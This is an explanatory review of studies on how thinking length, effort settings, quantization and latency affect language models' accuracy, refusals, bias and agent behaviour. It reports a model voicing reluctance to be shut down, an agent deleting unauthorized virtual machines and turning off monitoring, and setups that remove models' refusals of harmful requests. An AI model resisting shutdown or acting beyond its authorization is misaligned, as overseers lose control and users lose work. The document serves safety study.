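The first 11,500 extra tokens nearly doubled accuracy, and the next 4,000 lowered it by 0.9 points. That drop is less than one problem out of 60, too small to show that more thinking became harmful. The paper's counts of changed answers are inconsistent with these scores. It reports 79 changes from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and only 24 from wrong to right. A net loss of 55 right answers is impossible, because a score of 55.8% on 60 problems is only about 33 right answers. The study has stronger evidence of diminishing returns. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy reached its best at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

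Forcing a model to keep thinking for long enough can make it repeat itself and lose accuracy. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, suspected that this happened because old thoughts accumulated and may contradict one another. They changed the KV cache so that the model could attend only to the question, its first line of thought and the shortest of its later ones. Two small versions of DeepSeek R1 could then keep thinking without the usual decline, and their average accuracy on five reasoning tasks exceeded the best result from ordinary forced thinking. In these models, at least, the harm came from the old thoughts left in the context rather than from the amount of thinking.

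### Where thinking helps most

On mathematics and code, the gains from thinking are usually much larger than the losses reported in these studies. When DiffusionGemma wrote from left to right, thinking raised its AIME score by about 27 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 13. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, models could complete hundreds or thousands of steps with thinking, but only a handful without it.

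These tasks have intermediate results that a model can write down and use, and tasks without them gain less. In Caldarella and colleagues' study, one of the models, R1-VL, improved from 26.2% to 52.8% on mathematics problems with figures when it could think first, but only from 79.6% to 80.3% on questions about diagrams.

### Thinking about facts

Recalling a fact takes even less reasoning. If a model never learned a minor politician's birthday, thinking longer will not supply it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) makes the formal argument that thinking only processes information already in the model and the question.

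Researchers gave 14 models three sets of factual questions, without web access, and varied how much the models thought. They told most of the models to answer only if sure. For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently with more thinking, and false answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

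The main reason was that the models became more willing to answer. The share of all questions with a false answer is

share answered × share of those answers that are wrong

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After more thinking, it answers 70 and gets 38 right. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 38%, but its false answers rise from 10 to 32. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions the model had declined to answer when it thought less.

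The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. In one case, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong date. With more thinking, the false answer also tended to appear earlier in the reasoning and recur more often.

Thinking made a few models more cautious. Grok-3 mini's rate of false answers on SimpleQA fell 4.4 points at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an earlier mistake, it declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues also note that some thinking can still be better than none, but that the benefit of adding more levels off. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, for example, gained over 6 points of accuracy on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short.

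Models also differ in how readily they answer, whatever their effort setting. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate reached 50% because it more often answers when uncertain. Developers who want fewer false statements may gain more by encouraging the model to say "I don't know" or letting it search than by changing how long it thinks.

### Refusals and misaligned behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, states that reasoning helps the models follow specific policies and resist attempts to bypass safety rules. A model that thinks first may notice that a harmless-looking story is really a request it should refuse. OpenAI's claim comes from a description of the training, not from a test that varied the amount of thinking. Gema and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more thinking generally improved robustness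 as well as capability.

The paper's own safety results differed by model. One set of questions was about whether the model would mind being switched off, for example because a better assistant had become available. As Claude Sonnet 4 thought longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%.

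Without thinking, Sonnet 4 usually said that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often expressed reluctance to be switched off, but questioned whether the feeling was real. These are answers to a questionnaire, and a model that expresses reluctance may still do nothing to prevent a shutdown. Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because its trend was clear. Most of the other safety questions showed little change or no consistent pattern, so longer thinking does not generally make a model's answers less aligned.

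Evidence from agents is more worrying because their actions have consequences. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.5 continue partly finished coding sessions from its own staff, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol more often than GPT-5.5 for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or switching off monitoring.

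In one case from internal use, a user authorized a model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without the user's approval. It later wrote that some unsaved work might be lost.

OpenAI suspects that part of the increase arose because GPT-5.6 Sol is more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. An agent that keeps trying after hitting an obstacle will solve more tasks, but it will also have more chances to work around a restriction. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the two models were trained differently. To test it, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same sessions at several effort levels. The company stresses that such actions remained rare.

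Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety at every length of reasoning, since a model that looks safe with little thinking may behave differently with more. The GPT-5.6 card partly does this by showing how performance changes with effort instead of a single score. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

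### What an effort setting changes

Users usually choose a reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high, rather than a number of thinking tokens, and its effect depends on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists four levels, from low to max. At the default level, high, the model thinks at length about most requests, and at other levels it can be more or less selective.

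FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, found that the effort setting also affected how thoroughly Opus 4.6 worked. At low effort, the model made fewer tool calls and checked its findings against other sources less. It also ignored instructions to research thoroughly, a problem that went away at medium effort. By contrast, FutureSearch describes the similar settings for OpenAI and Gemini models as mainly limiting how much the model thinks.

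More effort doesn't reliably produce better research. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares models on more than 150 web research tasks, such as checking facts and finding datasets.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% in 413 seconds | 54.8% in 375 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% in 159 seconds | 55.0% in 461 seconds |
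| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% in 390 seconds | 47.9% in 631 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% in 526 seconds | 48.1% in 582 seconds |

FutureSearch concludes that higher effort can reduce accuracy, perhaps because models doubt good early findings and pursue less useful sources. But it gives no margins of error. If each task were scored as right or wrong, a score on 150 tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points, so differences of 2 points or less could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that high effort made little difference to accuracy on these tasks.

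The highest effort setting isn't always the best. Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, at high effort rather than max, according to Anthropic's correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Low effort and faster generation both shorten the wait, but low effort can remove searches and checks, while faster generation leaves them in place. Suppose Opus 4.6 spent 300 of its 461 seconds at high effort generating tokens and the other 161 waiting for websites. Generating tokens ten times as fast would cut the total to 191 seconds, close to the 159 seconds of low effort, and the model would still do all its research. If low-effort answers contain more mistakes, the missing work may be the cause, so comparing effort levels can't show whether faster generation makes answers less reliable.

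## Whether shortcuts damage alignment before accuracy

Quantization saves time by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, which makes its calculations less precise. Operators who use it usually check that the model's benchmark scores hold up. A model can pass that check and still refuse fewer harmful requests, or treat people less fairly, than before. Tests on small open models show that this happens, but some models lose accuracy before they start refusing less, and others refuse more after quantization.

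Judged by accuracy alone, moderate quantization appears to do little harm. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models kept their accuracy at 8 bits and lost at most about 1% when only the weights or only the KV cache was reduced to 4 bits. However, losses were up to four times as large on competition mathematics as on school problems.

### How rounding loses information

An operator rounds the weights once, before the model is deployed, so the same small errors affect every request. The KV cache doesn't exist until the model reads a prompt, so the system must round its values as the model runs. A smaller cache leaves more memory for longer conversations or more users.

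A 4-bit number can take 16 values, so a simple quantizer divides the range of the original numbers into 15 equal steps. The values 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 have a range of 1.5, which gives steps of 0.1, so all four can be stored exactly. If the value 30 is added, the steps grow to 2.

| Original value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small values with their own scale | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | – |
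| All five values on one scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

The large value is preserved, but three of the small ones become identical. Language models often produce such outliers because a few channels (positions in the lists of keys and values) have a much wider range than the rest. A quantizer can reduce this loss of detail by giving each small group of channels its own scale, which takes a little extra memory.

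### Refusals lost in the KV cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested whether rounding the cache changes what models refuse. They kept the weights at 16 bits and studied eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. The five test sets contained 1,894 prompts, including harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary instructions. A classifier model labelled the replies. The main measure was

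share of refusals lost = prompts refused at 16 bits but answered after rounding ÷ prompts refused at 16 bits

When quantized to 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, but its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts text on average, rose by only 3%. An operator who monitored only perplexity would probably have missed the loss of refusals.

Perplexity can miss such a change because it averages over all the tokens in a text, while a refusal often depends on the first few. The formula is

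perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that one of these probabilities falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in a text of 1,000 tokens. Perplexity rises by only about 0.2%. But if that token was the start of a refusal, the model will now usually write something else.

Qwen-2.5-7B was much more fragile. In the serving program vLLM, it lost 30.3% of its refusals when the cache used an 8-bit format called fp8_e5m2. This format covers a wide range of numbers in coarse steps, so the only values it has between 1 and 2 are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The loss was 7.1% with fp8_e4m3, whose steps are half as large in that interval, and 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding in even steps. All three formats use 8 bits, so an operator can't tell from the number of bits alone whether the model will keep its refusals.

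Other models kept refusing at much lower precision. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits, then 91.8% at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, although its perplexity had already risen to 31, so general quality failed first in that model. Qwen-2.5-7B lost both its refusals and its general quality under simulated 6-bit rounding. Its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, which any quality check would catch.

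A model can lose refusals of unsafe requests without becoming more permissive in general. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

The measure can overstate losses because it counts changes in only one direction. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts, and rounding turns four refusals into compliance and four compliant answers into refusals. The model still refuses 80 prompts, but the measured loss is 5%. Small losses may therefore be noise. Losses of 15% or 30% are hard to explain this way, especially as Qwen lost almost nothing with evenly spaced 8-bit steps.

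The effects of lost refusals and higher speed multiply. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests an hour and refuses 990 of them. If it loses 15.2% of those refusals, it complies with about 160 requests an hour instead of 10. If the smaller cache also lets it serve twice as many requests, and the share of harmful ones stays the same, it complies with about 320.

### Why refusals might be fragile

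Xu and colleagues build on earlier research which found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's internal values. A direction here is a particular weighted combination of the many numbers that the model computes for each token. Rounding adds noise in all directions. If the refusal directions carry a weak signal, noise that barely matters elsewhere can drown it out. In the paper's theory,

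signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

where α is the strength of the signal in the refusal directions relative to the average direction. If α is 0.001 and the overall signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the refusal signal is only as strong as the noise. Values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 would fit the results.

To find where the damage occurs, the team rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone removed 68.8% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, rounding the worst single layer removed 34.2%, but rounding any one of 12 layers, out of 32, removed more than 10%. Most of the damage came from rounding the cache's keys, not its values. The keys determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token.

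The team then gave each channel in the worst layer its own scale. In Gemma-2-9B, this prevented all of that layer's losses. The result fits the explanation in the numerical example, that outliers force coarse steps on the channels that matter for refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it prevented only 54.5% of the layer's losses, perhaps because some outliers were themselves important for refusal.

These findings suggest two repairs that don't require retraining. An operator can keep the most sensitive layers of the cache at 16 bits or give every group of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows the results on a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

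| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | 2.5% |

The method recovered between 52% and 98% of the lost refusals in models other than Llama, which had little to repair. It added less than 1% to latency and usually increased cache memory by 3% to 7%, though the increase was 47% for Phi-3.5-mini. Finding the right repair took about 35 minutes of chip time per model.

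Xu and colleagues report that their diagnosis identified the right repair for every model. But under their stated rule, models like Mistral-7B, where separate scales help and many layers are sensitive, should get both repairs, and they prescribed only separate scales. The evidence that the repairs work is stronger than the evidence that the rule is a reliable way to choose between them, so an operator should still test refusals after making a repair.

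### Good text from a model that refuses less

Rounding the weights can also remove refusals without an obvious loss of quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights each. Some versions used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at up to seven levels of precision. Eleven others were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round.

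For each combination, Kadadekar measured the quality of ordinary answers and the share of harmful requests refused. A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The table lists five of them.

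| Model and method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lowest GGUF level | +2.4 | −12.3 |

An AI judge supplied the main safety labels. When a second judge relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all nine combinations kept their classification. The rounding method mattered more than the number of bits. By the first judge's labels, the common 4-bit GGUF version changed each model's refusal rate by at most 2.7 percentage points, while AWQ and GPTQ changed some models' rates by more than 50.

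The quality score in the table measures how closely answers resemble reference texts. Rounding is unlikely to have improved a model with one billion weights, so its gain of 8.5 points probably reflects how the score works. The study shows that an operator can't infer refusals from this kind of score. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of tests of knowledge or skill.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured both safety and instruction following in Qwen3-4B, using 300 prompts per test. At 4-bit precision, the share of deceptive requests that the model complied with rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, while its instruction-following score fell only from 83.3% to 82.3%. The rise in compliance with deceptive requests is larger than chance would usually produce. Compliance with other unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could easily be chance.

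But general ability had also suffered. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 points, and its success rate on ordinary users' requests by 8.3. A wider set of benchmarks would have given an operator some warning of the damage, which tests of instruction-following alone would have missed.

Some apparent compliance is also broken text. Rounding the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits raised its measured compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the rounded model's replies to those requests were highly repetitive, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. The rounded model is useless for most purposes, and the added compliance probably includes many replies that would help nobody.

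### Rounding errors that increase refusals

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) examined why such studies disagree. Kaya wrote down the main tests before running them and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit versions.

On 400 prompts designed to get around its refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, continued into harmful text 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, when a test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Kaya's own labels gave a larger but much less certain increase. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

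Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the quantized model has the weights W + E. Kaya built further versions with the weights

W + aE

for several values of a, and others in which random errors of the same size replaced E. The random errors had almost no effect on average. The real error had a steadily larger effect as a grew. At half its normal size, it already made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although the model's predictions of ordinary text had barely changed. With the sign of the error reversed, both models' estimated shifts reversed too, though neither reversed shift was significant by itself.

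The direction of the change therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B, while Kadadekar found a loss of 22.7 points in another AWQ version of that model. The two studies used different prompts and separately made versions, and either difference could explain the gap.

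These results also complicate the explanation based on a few refusal directions. Kaya found that rounding the weights moved the models' internal values along the refusal direction, but it moved them about as much in some versions whose behaviour stayed the same. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction was nearly unchanged in every quantized model examined, including those that refused many fewer requests. Both studies rounded the weights and not the cache, so they don't refute the account by Xu and colleagues, but they do show that measuring this direction can't replace testing what the model refuses.

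The evidence on 8-bit weights is more reassuring. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts in one test, but the changes largely cancelled out. *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that 8-bit rounding barely changed how models internally separated dangerous from harmless prompts, while the effect of 4-bit rounding varied by model.

### Changes in demographic bias

Before most of this work on refusals, researchers had noticed that these shortcuts had unpredictable side effects in tests of bias. In *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024) applied five techniques, including quantization and the removal of some weights, to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They left out speculative decoding because it often produces the same output as the original model.

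In one of their six tests, models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differed only in age, gender and race. The bias score was the gap between the highest and lowest probability of a "yes", averaged over 70 scenarios. In LLaMA-2, AWQ raised the score from 0.22 to 0.49, while rounding the KV cache to 4 bits lowered it to 0.08.

The same technique could also have opposite effects on different models. In another test, the models read stereotyped statements after an instruction to disregard their content policy. With greedy decoding, AWQ raised Mistral's rate of agreement from 21% to 94% and lowered LLaMA-3.1's from 10% to zero. Rounding the KV cache did little harm overall, but it was tested only on the two LLaMA models because the software didn't support it for the others. LLaMA-3.1 was also one of the more robust models in the later refusal tests,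 so this result may not extend to other families.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found a more regular pattern across 13 benchmarks and four models, two of them reasoning models. Quantization tended to slightly increase stereotyping and unfair decisions in generated text, especially at the lowest precision, but it made toxic language less common. The 8-bit versions usually stayed close to the originals.

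Accuracy was again a poor guide to bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ quantization raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 63.1% to 64.8%. But its bias score, which measures how far answers lean towards stereotypes, rose from 3.8 to 7.0 on questions that the given text couldn't settle. In one of the reasoning models, a distilled version of Qwen, the bias score rose less, from 2.6 to 3.5, with no significant loss of accuracy. Reasoning models were generally less biased than the others before quantization, but it still affected them.

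The choice of measure can reverse the result. When Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to stereotyped sentences and their opposites, heavy quantization seemed to reduce bias. They attribute this to the models becoming less certain about both kinds of sentence. Generated text, which is closer to what users see, showed more stereotyping.

### Damage that agents' scores hide

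An agent's final score can stay the same while its individual actions get worse. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied quantized agents on a benchmark that simulates users and allows ten failed tool calls per attempt. Quantization increased the number of failed calls in some models, but the agents recovered from each one as reliably as before, so the extra failures stayed within the limit and did not lower their scores. An agent that makes six failed calls per task instead of three, for example, would still pass this benchmark but would fail on a system that locks users out after five.

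*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can likewise keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. But the choice of tasks, or the way the software reads an agent's tool calls, can determine whether the quantized version appears better or worse than the original, according to *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026).

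These three studies are about competence, and harmful actions by compressed agents are harder to measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), which examines models with compressed reasoning, reports results on a test of 176 harmful agent tasks only for models with enough skill. Weaker models are left out because they fail harmful tasks through inability rather than refusal. Likewise, a quantized agent that completes fewer harmful tasks may just have become worse at all tasks.

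Refusal is also a narrow measure of alignment. The OpenAI agent that deleted the wrong virtual machines was carrying out a legitimate request, so a refusal test would not have caught the problem. Most of the refusal tests are short and in English, although *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also tests safety in Korean and Arabic.

### Larger models and commercial services

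Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of them several generations old. Larger models may be less affected. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals. But at 2 bits, even Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4%.

There is little public evidence about frontier services. Xiaomi's fast mode uses 4-bit weights, while Cerebras promises unchanged precision for Ultrafast. Customers can't run a closed model at a higher precision to see what has changed, but its developer can. The developer can also train the model with the rounding in place, so that it learns to work around the errors. The tests on small models mostly applied rounding after training, so they can't show how many refusals a commercial service loses.

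People who download a compressed copy of a model often get one that a third party made with a single command after the developer's safety tests. Kaya recommends using 8-bit weights where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit copy directly with its original.

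## When a late answer is a wrong answer

Quantization can make a model succeed more often despite some loss of accuracy, if the model's answers would otherwise arrive too late. Most benchmarks don't measure this because nothing in the task changes while the model works. In many real tasks, conditions change before the model answers. Other traders close a price gap, an opponent in a game attacks, or a caller who hears only silence starts talking again. An agent that handles computer failures may decide to restart a server, which would have been correct when the failure began. But if the agent takes ten minutes to decide, the server may have recovered, and restarting it would cause a new outage.

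Delay can reduce the reward for a right answer, as in trading, or make the answer wrong, as when a robot closes its hand where a cup used to be.

### The value of an answer on arrival

A simple way to combine accuracy and delay is

value = chance of being right × worth at the moment of arrival

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 at the start and loses 0.05 every second, so it is worth nothing after 20 seconds. More thinking makes the answer more likely to be right but delays it. The table includes only the delay from token generation.

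| Thinking tokens | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 55% | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| Value at 50 tokens a second | 0.44 | **0.46** | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Value at 100 tokens a second | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.57** | 0.55 |

At 50 tokens a second, the model does best with 300 tokens of thinking, which take 6 seconds. Doubling the speed raises the best amount to 400 tokens, which take 4 seconds.

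Now suppose the doubling comes from a shortcut that loses some right answers. The best value at the higher speed is about a quarter higher, so the shortcut is worthwhile if it loses less than about a fifth of the right answers. If lateness doesn't reduce an answer's worth, its value is just its chance of being right, and the shortcut only does harm. The formula also assumes that a wrong answer has zero value. If mistakes lose money, a shortcut has to preserve more of the accuracy to be worthwhile.

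### Trading and fighting

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Their trading test replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices grows large enough, the models decide whether to trade, and those that respond sooner get better prices. In the other test, models play the fighting game Street Fighter against each other.

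Their method, FPX, runs some layers at 4 bits and the rest at 8. It first measures how much 4-bit arithmetic changes each layer's output:

relative error = size of the change ÷ size of the 16-bit output

The operator chooses what share of the layers to run at 4 bits, and FPX picks the layers with the smallest errors. The table shows the return on $10,000 over the trading day and the share of fights won against the same 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

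| Layers at 4 bits | Trading, 14 billion weights | Fighting, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% return, 801 ms | 72.5% won, 222 ms |
| 20% | 26.5% return, 713 ms | 77.5% won, 207 ms |
| 30% | – | 80.0% won, 200 ms |
| 40% | 12.9% return, 623 ms | 62.5% won, 192 ms |
| 60% | 0% return, 558 ms | 12.5% won, 178 ms |

The best precision differed between trading and Street Fighter because trading requires better judgement. In trading, the largest model made the most money even though it was the slowest, while every version of the 7-billion-weight model in the main results lost money. In Street Fighter, simple moves often win if they come quickly, so a smaller and more heavily compressed model did best. The 14-billion-weight model at 16 bits had the worst rating of all.

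A character in the game can perform only about five actions a second, so a model gains nothing by responding in less than 200 milliseconds. The 3-billion-weight model reached that limit with 30% of its layers at 4 bits. Further compression added errors without making the model usefully faster.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Each pair of models fought 40 matches, so the rise from 72.5% to 80% is three more wins and could easily be luck. The trading results cover a single day, and Kang and colleagues reported the setting that did best on that day. There is stronger evidence that 8-bit arithmetic beat 16-bit in the fighting game, winning 29 of 40 matches, and that heavy use of 4-bit arithmetic ruined performance on both tasks.

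### Games that don't wait

Thinking can also take too long. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Because the games count tokens instead of seconds, the results don't depend on the hardware.

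In the games, players cross a busy road, steer a growing snake towards food, or cook with a partner. The team compared a quick agent, which used DeepSeek-V3 to choose one action per step, with a deliberate agent, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to plan several actions ahead. A combined system, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. Its deliberate model kept planning across steps. Near the end of each step, its quick model used the current state and the unfinished plan to choose an action.

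The table averages the scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the highest score that any run achieved.

| Tokens per game step | Quick agent | Deliberate agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The deliberate agent did best when the game was slow but almost always failed when it was fast. In one case, it planned a route for a snake that had already moved, and the snake crashed into a wall. The quick agent's score didn't depend on time pressure, but it fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. It went for the nearest food without seeing the trap behind it. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.50.

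Combining the two has drawbacks. AgileThinker runs two models at once, and on the snake game at 4,000 tokens per step it scored 0.42, less than the quick agent's 0.48. The operator also has to decide how much of each step to give the quick model. An allowance of 500 tokens was too small for the quick model to use the plan.

The team repeated the test in real time, allowing six minutes per step. The model wrote about 21 tokens a second, or roughly 8,000 per step. AgileThinker again scored highest in all three games. If the same model wrote four times as fast, it could generate about 32,000 tokens per step. Judging by the table, that would raise the deliberate agent's score from about 0.11 to 0.92 without changing its weights or output probabilities.

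A single model can also learn when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on games that gradually sped up, and showed it each new state while it was still reasoning. They distinguished logic errors, where the model makes a bad move, from real-time errors, where it fails because it doesn't move in time.

In a road-crossing game run at 50 tokens per step, a model trained without time pressure lost every round by failing to act. A model with a fixed thinking limit always moved in time but lost 75.8% of rounds through bad moves. The model trained under time pressure won 69.3% of rounds, losing 19.0% by failing to act and 11.7% through bad moves. It also did better than a version of AgileThinker built on the same small model. These are simple games, and the training method requires control over the speed of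 the environment.

### Decisions that go out of date

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests decisions that stay in force until the next one arrives. In one scenario, a call centre's software must pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details. If the decision to pause is right but two seconds late, the recorder captures part of the card number. The benchmark therefore measures the share of time that the decision in force is correct. The table averages this share over update intervals of 0.5 to 8 seconds.

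| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy ignoring time | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev, a fast decision model | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra was almost never wrong about the situation it was given, but that situation had often changed by the time it answered. If an answer takes L seconds and the correct decision changes every D seconds on average, even a perfect model is right for a share of time of only about

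1 − L/D

provided that the situation never changes faster than the model answers. Astra typically took 2.35 seconds. If the correct decision changed every 5 seconds, the limit would be 53%.

Switching off reasoning helped Terra, although its accuracy fell by 14 points, but hurt Luna, whose accuracy fell by 46. The ranking also changed with the pace of events. With eight seconds between updates, Astra was correct 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%.

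As in the games, combining a fast and a slow model worked best. A fast model called Perplexity Decider scored 63.4% alone and 69.5% when Astra corrected it. But the slow model's corrections must not replace decisions based on newer information. When Lin and Wang allowed this with Jev and Terra at one-second intervals, the pair was correct 49.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Jev alone. They calculated these combined results from separate recordings, and all the scenarios are synthetic.

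Voice agents show a similar conflict. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), no system scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and conversational experience. Among systems that convert speech to text, process it and convert the reply back to speech, the two that scored higher on conversational experience responded faster but were less accurate.

Sending harder requests to a slower model in the background can help. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a prototype that did this and completed 122 of 134 spoken tasks. On short tasks, the prototype took 1.59 seconds, compared with 1.49 for the quick model alone. On multi-step tasks, it took 43 seconds compared with 68, though that comparison covers only six cases.

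### Robots and moving targets

A delay of a tenth of a second can make a robot fail at a task. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) added delays to models that turn camera images and instructions into short sequences of movements. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. When the plate barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

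Part of the harm came from outdated images. At that speed, the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of its centre. The robot also stopped moving while the model computed, so it fell behind the target. Letting it continue with earlier movements in the meantime raised the success rate for dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5% for one model, but only from 30% to 32% for another.

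### Tasks that can wait

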